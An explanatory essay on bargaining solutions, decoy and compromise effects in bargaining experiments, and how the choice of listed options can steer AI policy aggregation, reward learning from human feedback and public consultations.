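*Bargaining* (2023) proposes two more solutions that move gradually away from Nash's by replacing parts of IIA. One replacement requires the outcome to stay the same when the disagreement point worsens, provided the additional room for cooperation contains nothing better for both players. Such an axiom could help against a developer who derives the disagreement point from the list and adds a dominated policy such as (4.9,0) to lower it.

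### Letting several policies win

For rules that allow ties, *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* splits IIA into two requirements. When the set of options shrinks, every original winner that is still available must still win. When the set grows and at least one original winner still wins, all the other original winners must still win too.

Most critics attack the first requirement, but Nakada and Nakamura also question the second in their paper. Suppose an equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a higher total utility both win because nobody can say which is better. Then E′ becomes available, and everyone prefers it to E. It seems natural to choose U and E′ and drop E. The second requirement forbids this because if U still wins, E must win too.

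Nakada and Nakamura keep the first requirement but weaken the second, so that the original winners must all remain only if none of the added options wins. This still rules out every decoy, but an added option that becomes a winner can now displace some of the original winners.

The resulting rules return every option that no other option clearly improves on. The Nash rule is at one extreme, and at the other is a rule that eliminates only options that are worse for everyone than some other option. A rule in between might eliminate a policy only if another is better for both groups or has a Nash product more than 10 percent higher. With A, B and C on the list, A and B would both win, since their products are 28 and 30, and C would lose. Adding (16,2), with a product of 32, would eliminate A but not B.

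Someone still has to choose between the winners. If the developer does, it can pick A without editing the list. If the groups draw lots with equal chances, the developer can add the near-clone of A worth (7.6,3.9), whose product of 29.64 is high enough to win too. This raises the chance of getting A or its near-clone from one half to two thirds. Leaving A and B unranked may be more honest than picking B by a narrow margin, but it gives more power to whoever controls the final choice.

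### Adding up the groups' shares

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules can rank a lottery above every option in it, which an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility would never do. If such an arbitrator chooses an option when lotteries are unavailable, that option should still be among the best choices when lotteries become available. Peitler calls this condition "no benefit of randomization."

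Both rules violate it. Suppose two parties can each get a utility between 0 and 1, but they can't both get more than 0.5. Peitler's proof works with any cutoff strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Without lotteries, the Nash rule chooses (1,0.5) and (0.5,1), each with a product of 0.5. The equal-shares version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses (0.5,0.5).
2. With lotteries, the parties can toss a fair coin between (1,0.5) and (0.5,1), which gives each an expected utility of 0.75.
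3. Both rules now choose the coin toss and reject everything they chose before.

The Nash rule does the same in the running example, where it drops B in favor of a lottery over A and B.

Peitler's alternative is relative utilitarianism, which divides each group's gain by its largest possible gain and adds the results. A scores 7/7 + 4/6 = 1.667 and B scores 5/7 + 6/6 = 1.714, so B wins. A lottery's score is the average of its policies' scores, so B remains a best choice when the groups can draw lots.

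The argument for this rule on the list of A and B runs as follows:

1. Divide the gains by the ideals, so that A becomes (1,0.667) and B becomes (0.714,1).
2. Consider another list containing B, its mirror image (1,0.714), and the points (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0). Efficiency and symmetry make B and its mirror image the winners.
3. Let the groups draw lots. Both winners must still win, and a further axiom says that any mixture of two winners also wins. Every outcome whose shares add up to 1.714 is now a winner.
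4. Remove everything except A, B and the disagreement point. The ideals haven't changed and B is still available, so a weak form of IIA keeps B as the winner. A loses because its shares add up to only 1.667.

The weak form of IIA in the last step applies only when the ideals stay the same, as in Roth's condition for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Peitler notes that full IIA would contradict the other axioms. Decoys that leave the ideals unchanged therefore can't change the relative utilitarian outcome, but other decoys can, because the rule divides utilities by those of the best options on the list. The table shows the winners without lotteries.

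| Policies on the list | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | B | B |
| A, B, (12,1) | B | A | B |
| A, B, (1,12) | B | B | A |
| A, B, (40,1) | (40,1) | A | (40,1) |

Under relative utilitarianism, Group 2 is hurt by a decoy that it loves, whereas under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule Group 1 benefits from one that it loves. Moving from A to B takes two units from Group 1 and gives two units to Group 2. With only A and B on the list, those two units are a larger fraction of Group 2's ideal than of Group 1's, so B wins. Adding (1,12) doubles Group 2's ideal, so its two units count for half as much and A wins. A decoy as small as (1,7.1) would also make A win.

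Relative utilitarianism also lacks the protection that lotteries provide under the other rules. Even if the groups can draw lots, the policy (40,1) wins outright and leaves Group 2 with 1.

Peitler shows that a rule can satisfy full IIA if it gives up scale invariance and adds the groups' gains without dividing them. That makes sense when the utilities have an absolute meaning, such as how much people would pay for an outcome. This rule blocks all decoys, but it picks C in the running example. Nakamura finds a similar tradeoff for rules that multiply utilities. If such a rule satisfies full IIA but not scale invariance, it no longer needs to divide by the ideals, but someone has to supply a common scale.

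### Is it fair to let a lottery change the choice?

Peitler's condition rules out a preference many people find fair, which is to toss a coin when two people want the same indivisible item. The Nash rule selects the coin toss, but an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility and cares equally about both people would be just as willing to hand the item directly to either of them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have doubts about the coin toss too. They imagine James, who is unsure whether to give a charity budget to poverty relief or animal welfare. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to spending, the Nash rule ranks splitting the money equally with giving it all to one cause chosen by a lottery with matching odds. People who like the split would probably like the lottery less. Similarly, groups that would accept an AI policy worth 5.5 to each might object to a lottery over A and B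 with the same expected value.

Peitler offers three explanations for the appeal of the coin toss. People may value being treated equally in public, in which case a public toss is a better outcome than a secret one and the utilities should reflect that. A toss is also an obvious way to break a tie, which is compatible with the theory. Finally, it stops a biased arbitrator from giving the item to a favorite, but Peitler sets this reason aside because the theory assumes an unbiased arbitrator.

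That assumption is hard to accept when the developer writes the list and may favor one of the policies on it. Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, lotteries limit how much either group can be harmed by adding extreme policies to the list. Peitler accepts that limiting a biased arbitrator can be a good reason to randomize. A developer could therefore agree that lotteries have no value in themselves and still allow them as a check on its own power, as long as it doesn't also control the draw.

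## Do people who bargain ignore the options they reject?

A losing policy such as C = (12,1) can't change which single policy the Nash rule picks from a fixed disagreement point. Only experiments can show whether people who bargain also ignore the options they reject. The answer matters if the groups negotiate over the list themselves instead of handing their utilities to a formula, or if the list affects how they rate the policies on it.

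Economists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with pairs of students bargaining over small sums of money. In some experiments, removing options that a pair would have rejected anyway made no difference. In others, a deal that almost nobody accepted changed which deal many pairs reached. None of these experiments involved AI policies.

### Capping what one side can get

In *Two-person bargaining*, Nydegger and Owen (1974) reported an early test with 60 male undergraduates, seated in pairs across a table. Ten pairs had to agree on how to split a dollar or get nothing. Another ten did the same, but Player 1 could receive at most 60 cents. An even split was still possible, so IIA predicts no change. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts 37.5 cents for Player 1 and 62.5 for Player 2, because the cap lowers Player 1's ideal payoff. All twenty of these pairs split the dollar evenly.

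The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to Player 1 and one cent to Player 2. Scale invariance predicts 30 chips each. Every pair gave 20 chips to Player 1 and 40 to Player 2, so both earned 40 cents. Nydegger and Owen therefore found support for IIA but not for the Nash rule, which also requires scale invariance.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, consider the dollar experiment a weak test of IIA. An even split gave both people the same amount and wasted nothing, so it was an obvious choice with or without the cap.

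Bargaining face to face may also have made the pairs' results more uniform. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) suggests this, comparing the dollar experiment with the same researchers' 1979 experiment, in which people bargained anonymously through computer terminals. Those pairs divided lottery tickets, and each person's share was their chance of winning a personal prize. If both prizes were a dollar and one person could hold at most 60 percent of the tickets, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would put the other person 25 percentage points ahead. Among the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, the uncapped person led by an average of 1.9 points. Among the 8 pairs who knew only their own prize, the capped person led by an average of 1.3 points. These averages fit IIA, but individual pairs varied widely.

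Navarro and Veszteg ran a larger test with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned real money, and could chat and make offers freely. The experimenters varied how many eggs each person's hens laid, what each person kept if talks failed, and whether one person paid a 66 percent tax on earnings above a threshold. The tax in effect deleted options by putting some high payoffs out of reach.

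In one treatment, both people's hens laid one egg each, and one person paid the tax on earnings above 75. The tax didn't apply to an even split of 75 hens each, but it lowered that person's ideal payoff, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would cut their share to about 66 hens. Most pairs still split the hens evenly, as they had without the tax. Across all treatments, a tax that left the usual agreement available lowered the taxed person's earnings by about 2.6 units (a unit was one euro cent or one yen), an effect significant only at the 10 percent level.

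When a tax put the usual agreement out of reach, the taxed person got about 11 units less and the other person about 10 more. Navarro and Veszteg count this as support for individual monotonicity, the axiom behind the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. As with the poker chips, scale invariance failed. When one person's hens laid twice as many eggs, the most common agreement gave that person 50 hens and the other 100, so that both earned the same. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both assume scale invariance, so they predicted the agreements poorly. The most frequent result was equal division of the money, which satisfies IIA.

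### A compromise that Nash's axioms exclude

Nydegger and Owen had a doubt about IIA that their own experiment didn't address. In their example, two diners must order the same dish to get a discount. One prefers steak to roast beef, the other prefers the reverse, and they settle on steak. The waiter then remembers the shrimp, which the first diner likes least and the second likes most. Roast beef is now both diners' second choice, and Nydegger and Owen thought they would probably switch to it, even though neither would order the shrimp.

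*What Price Compromise?* (Bone, Hey and Suckling, 2006) tested how much people will give up for such a middle option. At the University of York, 128 students bargained in pairs over which of three bags to draw a ball from. A yellow ball meant a prize for one student, a blue ball meant a prize for the other, and a red ball meant no prize for either.

| Bag | Yellow | Blue | Red | Chance of winning for each person | Product |
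|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 75% and 25% | 0.188 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 0 | 25% and 75% | 0.188 |
| C, one red ball | 4 | 4 | 1 | 44% each | 0.198 |
| C, two red balls | 4 | 4 | 2 | 40% each | 0.160 |

With one red ball, Bag C has the highest Nash product. Adding a second red ball drops it below both other bags, and giving one person more bargaining weight can't put it back in first place. Altruism can't either. If each person also values the other's winning, the red balls make Bag C even less attractive, because they can leave both people with nothing.

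The students did not bargain as the theory predicts. They took turns making offers by computer, with short messages, and each rejection had a 15 percent chance of ending the talks. When Bag C held two red balls, 46 of 64 negotiations (72 percent) ended in agreement on it. When it held one, 66 percent did. One student told a partner that the red balls were "a fair price to pay for equality".

Bag C was less popular when a rejection ended the talks 85 percent of the time, which pressured the second person to accept whatever the first proposed. Under this pressure, pairs agreed on Bag C in 53 percent of negotiations with one red ball and 34 percent with two. Bone and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to self-interested proposers who expected to get away with asking for their favorite bag, since hardly any messages complained about the red balls.

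The result counts against Nash's axioms as a group, but it doesn't show that IIA is the one that fails, because nobody removed a bag to see whether the agreement changed. The egalitarian rule satisfies IIA and would also choose Bag C, since Bag C gives the worse-off person a 40 percent chance instead of 25. The students may have been comparing their chances of winning with each other's, which scale invariance forbids. Bone and colleagues kept the size of the prizes secret to stop people from comparing money, but the students could see the number of balls.

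### Changing the list directly

Testing IIA means offering people a longer list and a shorter one. Galeotti and colleagues (2018) did this with 112 participants at the University of East Anglia. Each list held two or three contracts, and each contract stated how many points each person would get, with 20 points worth £1. Pairs had two minutes to chat and click on the same contract. If they didn't choose the same one, both earned nothing. Everyone played 22 rounds with changing partners and was paid for three of them, chosen at random.

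When the list contained (50,50) and (40,70), 61 percent of pairs chose the equal contract. When it also contained (70,40), 71 percent did (p = 0.049). If IIA held for every pair, adding a contract could not systematically make (50,50) more popular. The change is in the direction predicted by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which picks (40,70) from the shorter list and (50,50) from the longer one. But under that rule every pair would switch, and the observed shift was about 11 percentage points.

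Across eleven such comparisons, pairs chose the equal contract 39.6 percent of the time when there were two unequal contracts and 35.0 percent when there was one (p = 0.05). The difference was in the expected direction in eight comparisons. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages, because in some comparisons the equal contract paid both people less than any unequal contract did. In those cases, a few pairs may have chosen it to end a deadlock over which unequal contract to accept.

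When two mirror-image contracts such as (40,120) and (120,40) were available, pairs often chose between them by playing rock-paper-scissors in the chat. They almost never did this when only one unequal contract was on the list. Losers nearly always complied with the result, though nothing bound them to. This suggests that a group might also honor a lottery between AI policies, although losing four pounds in a laboratory is easier to accept than living with an AI system one dislikes.

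The game also makes the compromise effect more surprising. Self-interested people who played it could expect 80 points each from (40,120) and (120,40), compared with 50 from an equal contract. Adding the second unequal contract still raised agreement on (50,50) from 32 to 46 percent, though that single comparison was not statistically significant.

### The attraction and compromise effects

Psychologists and marketing researchers had already found that decoys affect people choosing alone. *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2021) looked for two of these effects in pairs of people bargaining. The researchers used the same procedure as in their earlier study, with 272 participants in the first experiment and 16 further sessions in the second.

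When two people bargain over the contracts (40,60) and (60,40), neither contract has an advantage because they are mirror images. About 46 percent of pairs agree on each, and the rest fail to agree. When (80,20) is added, (60,40) becomes each person's second choice and agreement on it rises to 55 percent, which is called the compromise effect. Only 3 percent of pairs accept (80,20).

To test the attraction effect, the experimenters instead added (50,30), a contract meant to make (60,40), the target, more appealing. It is worse than (60,40) for both people, but worse than (40,60) only for Person 2. Agreement on (60,40) rose to 52 percent, a change too small to be statistically significant in either experiment. The effect was much clearer when the target gave the two people nearly equal payoffs and its rival did not.

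The table gives the share of pairs that agreed on the target (the second contract in each row) before and after the addition. The p-values come from one-tailed tests comparing session averages.

| Original contracts | Added contract | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (40,60), (60,40) | (80,20), compromise | 46% to 55%, p = 0.050 | 46% to 54%, p = 0.036 |
| (40,60), (60,40) | (50,30), attraction | 46% to 52%, p = 0.112 | 46% to 52%, p = 0.121 |
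| (40,120), (65,55) | (120,40), compromise | 75% to 88%, p = 0.007 | 72% to 81%, p = 0.012 |
| (40,120), (65,55) | (55,45), attraction | 75% to 88%, p = 0.009 | 72% to 89%, p < 0.001 |
| (40,120), (60,60) | (120,40), compromise | 92% to 91%, no increase | 88% to 90%, p = 0.286 |

With this many comparisons, a few significant results could arise by chance, but the main ones appeared again with new participants. Pooling all the relevant lists in the second experiment gives p = 0.004 for the compromise effect and p < 0.001 for the attraction effect. However, IIA allows either of the mirror-image contracts to win and doesn't specify how often pairs should choose each, so Galeotti and colleagues had to assume that tied contracts are equally likely.

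The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can account for some compromise effects, because adding a contract like (80,20) raises one person's ideal payoff. None of the three rules can account for the attraction effect if the disagreement point and the scale are fixed.

An alternative called fallback bargaining uses only each person's ranking of the contracts. The two people first look for a contract that both rank first. If there is none, they look for one in both people's top two, and so on down the list. With (40,60), (60,40) and (50,30), Person 1 ranks (40,60) last and Person 2 ranks (50,30) last, so only (60,40) is in both people's top two. The procedure predicts both effects, but on every list, which the experiments contradict.

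### When a decoy fails

An equal split was the main obstacle to decoys, though it didn't always stop them. When (60,60) competed with (40,120), around nine in ten pairs chose the equal split whatever else was on the list, so a decoy had little room to make it more popular. Decoys meant to help (40,120) didn't significantly increase its popularity. Lowering the equal contract to (50,50) made it less dominant, and a compromise effect appeared, with agreement rising from 69 to 77 percent (p = 0.013).

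Decoys moved agreements from very unequal contracts to less unequal ones much more easily than the reverse. With only (40,120) and (65,55) on the list, 18 percent of pairs chose (40,120). That share did not change when the list also included (30,130), which made (40,120) the compromise, or when it instead included (30,110), which is worse for both sides than (40,120).

In the running example, adding C makes A the compromise, since Group 1 ranks the policies C, A, B and Group 2 ranks them B, A, C. But A = (7,4) is more unequal than B = (5,6). If these numbers were pounds, the experiments suggest that adding C would move negotiators toward A less than it moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, which switches to A outright. A list-maker who preferred the more equal policy would find it easier to steer the negotiation.

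Small details of a decoy could matter more than how extreme it was. Adding (155,5) to the list helped (65,55) about as much as adding (120,40), even though no pair accepted (155,5). Adding (50,50) didn't help (65,55), because 14 percent of pairs chose the new contract for its equality. Changing (50,50) to (55,45) removed that appeal and produced one of the largest effects in the study.

Decoys also shortened negotiations by 8 to 13 percent on average, perhaps because they gave people a reason to prefer one contract. A list-maker could therefore defend an extra option as a way to speed up agreement. Galeotti and colleagues describe how a manager might use the same trick in hiring, by shortlisting a more extreme version of a favored candidate to make the favorite look moderate. They expect this to work better for a candidate with broad appeal than for one who divides the committee.

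### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the options are compared. Nydegger and Owen's pairs could divide a dollar almost any way they liked, and the 60-cent cap left possible deals on both sides of the even split. Either player could still ask for 55 cents, so the even split remained a compromise. Removing (70,40) from a list of three contracts is more drastic, because (50,50) then has an alternative on only one side and is no longer the middle option for either player.

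The hens were nearly as divisible as the dollar, so the same explanation fits Navarro and Veszteg's results. But their experiment is harder to dismiss as a weak test, because irrelevant taxes still made little difference when one person's hens laid twice as many eggs and equal earnings no longer maximized the pair's total. IIA may describe bargaining over a finely divisible good fairly well, and better than it describes bargaining over a few fixed packages.

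Nydegger and Owen's sample was also too small to detect effects like those in the contract experiments, which were mostly between 5 and 20 percentage points. In a group of ten pairs, a shift of 10 points is one pair choosing differently. They could still have detected the large move that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts.

A short list of AI policies resembles the contracts more than the dollar, because the groups can't adjust a policy by a small amount. If representatives of the groups negotiated over such a list, the policies they rejected could plausibly affect which one they chose.

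### From pairs of students to AI policies

That inference is uncertain because bargaining over AI policy differs greatly from the experiments. The experiments involved two people, who could usually talk freely and in most cases knew exactly how much money each deal would pay both of them. An AI policy affects large groups and has no set monetary value, and members of one group may not know how much another group values it. Galeotti and colleagues expect decoys to have more influence where exact payoffs don't draw attention to equality and total earnings. But they note that people who know only their own payoffs can't easily tell which contract is a compromise or which dominates another, so the overall effect of hiding the other person's payoffs is unclear.

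A developer who applies the Nash formula to survey answers avoids negotiation, but the answers may still depend on which policies are listed. If people rate A more highly because C makes it look moderate, the decoy has influenced the ratings before the developer applies the formula. This could happen even if the developer doesn't rescale the ratings to the best and worst listed policies. The bargaining experiments recorded agreements, not ratings, so they can't show whether it would. A direct test would ask one random group to rate A and B and another to rate A, B and C, then compare the two groups' ratings of A and B.

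Developers might also let AI agents negotiate on the groups' behalf. Recent experiments with such agents have studied the quality of their deals, not whether their choices satisfy IIA. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that language models could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get better terms. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers and less on how much each side valued the issues. An extreme policy might therefore influence these agents if it is proposed first, even if nobody expects it to be accepted, though the experiment didn't test that.

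In the 160 bargaining tasks of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the models reached agreements easily, but only 8.5 percent of Claude's deals and 8.1 percent of GPT-5.4's were both fair and efficient. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people and language models in the same trading game. The models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, whereas people made strategic concessions shaped by ideas of fairness. People and models could have similar total earnings despite these differences, so a finding about how decoys affect people may not carry over to AI negotiators even if their average deals look alike.

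The closest evidence on decoys comes from two old models choosing alone rather than bargaining. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that adding a weaker job candidate could make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to pick the candidate who dominated the weaker one, although the effect didn't appear in every test. GPT-4 also showed a strong compromise effect, favoring the candidate with the most balanced qualifications.

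## Who sets the options for AI systems, and what effect has been measured?

Developers and researchers usually set the options. They choose which responses human raters compare, which actions a bargaining rule can pick, and which priorities members of the public can support. The way they train a system also limits what it will recommend. Researchers have measured effects at two of these points, though not in bargaining over AI policies. Adding near-duplicate responses can change what a model learns to prefer, and alignment training makes a model harder to steer away from its default recommendation.

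### Decisions that come before anyone votes

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, analyzes AI systems meant to follow the combined values of society. Their designers must decide whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to society's combined values, because the decisions determine what those values are.

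Choosing which options to list is mostly a part of measurement. Baum's examples of biased measurement include loaded survey questions and limits on the options people may select. Designers can also bias the result without appearing to do anything wrong. If several methods are ethically defensible, they can choose the one that favors the outcome they want and defend it on principle. Similarly, a developer could have respectable reasons, such as cost or legal risk, for dropping any of ten policies, but drop only the ones it dislikes.

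Baum also warns that if AI systems had standing, someone could copy them in large numbers to dominate the result. Duplication affects the three bargaining rules differently. If the developer enters Group 1 twice in the running example, where A = (7,4) and B = (5,6), A's Nash product becomes 7 × 7 × 4 = 196 and B's becomes 5 × 5 × 6 = 150, so A wins. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules still choose B, because the smallest share and the smallest gain don't depend on how often a group appears. A developer could do this without any AI voters by splitting Group 1 into two groups with the same values.

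The taxonomy also covers interference after the design is fixed, from disinformation to killing people who hold rival values. Baum takes most of the examples from human politics, such as gerrymandering and sham elections, and notes that few AI systems of this kind were in use. The paper describes what designers could do but doesn't measure how often they do it.

### The responses that human raters compare

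Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score responses, and further training pushes the chatbot toward high-scoring responses. The responses the annotators see are the candidate list. A language model usually generates them, but the developer chooses the model, the prompts and any filters.

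Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, treat this training as a form of voting. They define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random response from the same pool. Standard reward learning ranks responses by this score, provided that it has unlimited comparisons and can give each response any reward. The proof runs as follows:

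1. The usual statistical model, called Bradley–Terry, assumes that the chance of response y beating response z depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(y) − r(z).
2. At the best fit, the rewards reproduce each response's average win rate. The Borda score of y therefore equals the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the pool, where σ is an increasing function that turns a difference into a probability.
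3. Every response faces the same pool, and the average rises with r(y). A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward.

The average depends on what is in the pool. Language models often express the same answer in many slightly different ways, so some answers take up more of the pool than others. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

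Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, give an example in which one copy changes the winner. Three types of annotator judge the responses a, b and c:

| Share of annotators | Strength of a | Strength of b | Strength of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 30% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

An annotator picks one response over another with a probability equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. The first type therefore picks a over b 10 times out of 11. Across all annotators, a beats b 64 percent of the time, b beats c 64 percent of the time, and c beats a 55 percent of the time. Adding up each response's win rates, with one half for a comparison with itself, gives these scores:

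| Response | Original score | Score after adding a copy of c |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The copy is another opponent that usually loses to b and usually beats a, so b overtakes a. The copy is a decoy, since nobody's preferences have changed and c still loses.

Some developers first reduce each pair of responses to a majority verdict. As Halpern and colleagues explain, training then ranks responses by how many of these contests they win. Adding a copy of c still changes the ranking, because the three original responses win one contest each and the copy gives b a second win.

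### A training method that discounts near-duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues propose weighting each response by how unusual it is. Their method represents responses as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. A response's weight is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. Each comparison between two responses counts in proportion to the product of their weights.

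Their example places responses at three corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-duplicate of the response at (1,1) at (0.9,1), the original's weight falls to 0.025 and the duplicate gets 0.395. Together they have a weight of 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. In the example with a, b and c, splitting c's weight between the two copies restores a's lead.

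Adding a near-duplicate response provably changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the duplicate is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that annotators value similar responses similarly and that the data reflect the population's true win rates.

Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the averages barely changed. The experiment used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice.

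The method is still vulnerable to agenda control because it gives more weight to responses that have no close neighbors. Someone who can't gain by adding fifty paraphrases might gain by adding one response unlike the others. The developer must also define the space of all possible responses, and that choice affects every weight.

### Do clones matter to the three bargaining rules?

If the developer knows the groups' utilities, exact clones are harmless. A copy of A is also worth (7,4), so it adds no new point to the graph. The feasible set and the ideal point stay the same, with or without lotteries, and the disagreement point does too, even if the developer takes it from the worst listed values. All three rules therefore give the groups the same utilities as before. The only exception is when a tie is broken at random, because listing one of the tied policies twice raises its chance of selection.

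Copies of a policy can matter if the developer has to learn the utilities from comparisons. Suppose the developer uses a policy's average win rate within a group as that group's utility and treats a win rate of zero as disagreement. Everyone in Group 1 prefers C to A and A to B, while everyone in Group 2 prefers B to A and A to C. The developer lists several copies of C, and members who compare two copies choose each one half the time.

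| Copies of C | A | B | C | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50,0.50) | (0.17,0.83) | (0.83,0.17) | A | A | A |
| 4 | (0.25,0.75) | (0.08,0.92) | (0.67,0.33) | C | A | C |
| 5 | (0.21,0.79) | (0.07,0.93) | (0.64,0.36) | C | C | C |

With five copies of C, all three rules choose C, the policy Group 2 likes least. Group 1's estimated utility for A falls because A loses to every copy of C, and Group 2's estimated utility for C rises because the copies tie with one another. The Nash and egalitarian rules are unaffected by decoys when utilities are fixed, but here they switch to C with fewer copies than the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does.

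Proper reward learning is less sensitive to clones than raw win rates are. Procaccia and colleagues note that if all the comparisons come from one person whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the estimates approach that person's true rewards as the data grow. Clones then stop mattering. The problem in their example comes from pooling people who disagree. Zhong and colleagues' Nash-based training method avoids pooling across parties by estimating a separate reward function for each, but a party whose own members disagree could still be vulnerable.

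### Who chose the options in systems that use these rules?

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) presents a framework that predicts the likely outcomes of each action, estimates how much each stakeholder would value them, and uses a compromise rule to choose an action. It can apply several such rules, including Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and one that maximizes the lowest utility.

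They tested it on two problems. For loans, the actions were to grant the loan, grant a smaller amount or refuse, and the stakeholders were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. For a child health program, the only actions were to treat or not to treat, and the stakeholders were a healthcare provider, a policy maker and a parent. The researchers fixed these actions, wrote the formulas for what each stakeholder wanted and added random noise, so no real stakeholders took part in the tests of this participatory framework. They present the tests as illustrations and say that real uses should ideally draw on input from real stakeholders.

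The short lists limited which outcomes any rule could select. The smaller loan, an obvious compromise, was available only because the researchers listed it. The health problem had no middle option, such as a shorter course of visits.

The framework also has a second list, the decision rules themselves. It scores each rule on measures such as accuracy and fairness, rescales every measure so that the worst rule gets 0 and the best gets 1, and selects the rule with the highest weighted total. A rule that nobody would use can therefore decide which rule wins. Suppose rule X scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.60 for fairness, and rule Y scores 0.70 and 0.75. With equal weights they tie, but adding a third rule that is no better than X or Y on any measure can break the tie either way. If the third rule scores 0.40 and 0.60, Y wins by 0.875 to 0.5. If it scores 0.70 and 0.30, X wins by 0.833 to 0.5.

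The options are less visible in Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), *Maximin Relative Improvement*, which applies the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to machine learning. Several groups must share one predictor, for example a formula that estimates income. The disagreement point is a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. Each group's ideal is the predictor that works best for that group alone. A group's share of its largest possible gain, which the paper calls its relative improvement, is

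(baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error).

In one test, Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. Age could reduce the prediction error about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. A common method that minimizes the largest shortfall from a group's best result achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74 percent for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky method achieved 57 percent for both groups.

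The engineers choose the input data and a class of formulas, which together determine every available predictor. Because nobody lists the predictors one by one, planting a single decoy is harder, but the choice of class can have a similar effect. Han and colleagues write that under the axiom of individual monotonicity, richer classes do not harm any group. But new data that greatly improve predictions for only one group raise that group's ideal, and the axiom then doesn't protect the other group, just as it doesn't protect Group 2 from C.

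Lotteries also add nothing useful here if the error measure is convex, as squared error is. Averaging two predictors' outputs gives a predictor whose expected error, for every group, is no higher than that of choosing between the two by coin toss. Two AI policies generally can't be averaged in this way, so the list-maker has to put a compromise policy on the list.

### Who writes the options in public consultations?

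AI developers have given the public varying control over the options when asking for input. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a chatbot. The organizers wrote some opening statements, and participants could add their own. The organizers then removed unsuitable and duplicate statements and turned the popular ones into principles for training a model. In 2025, OpenAI had about 1,000 people around the world rank responses from its models. Participants could explain their rankings, but OpenAI supplied the prompts and responses and decided which changes to make to its written rules for model behavior.

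In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago asked 746 Americans to help divide budgets for AI safety. Each person joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them after an interview, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for the discussion, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

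Anthis and colleagues wrote the options. Each of six topics had four priorities, and the budget had to be split among them. For AI and the economy, the priorities were growth, laws protecting human work, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income. The task offered no way to fund a fifth, so someone who wanted shorter working hours could not put money toward them. The researchers wanted wording that was easy to understand and reflected major policy debates. They also chose it so that simulated people would spread their money fairly evenly over the four priorities, so the resulting division of opinion partly reflects how the list was written.

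The researchers had first tried letting AI agents write the policies from scratch. In 1,000 simulated discussions about how groups of AI agents should behave, the agents agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. Of the final policies, 916 required human approval for some actions, while only 35 protected agents that report problems. Letting language models write an open list of options therefore doesn't guarantee that the options will vary. The researchers switched to budgets because they wanted real disagreement.

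The study did measure other kinds of influence. Agents pulled the final budget closer to their person's wishes when they wrote more, cooperated less, stated exact numbers or spoke later. In a version that used only Google's models, the final budget was 75 percent similar to the one preferred by a simulated person whose agent took part, and 69 percent similar for a simulated person whose agent did not. Similarity was about 1.8 percentage points higher for an agent that spoke last than for one that spoke first. But everyone discussing a topic had the same list of four priorities, so the experiment can't show how much a different list would have changed the budget.

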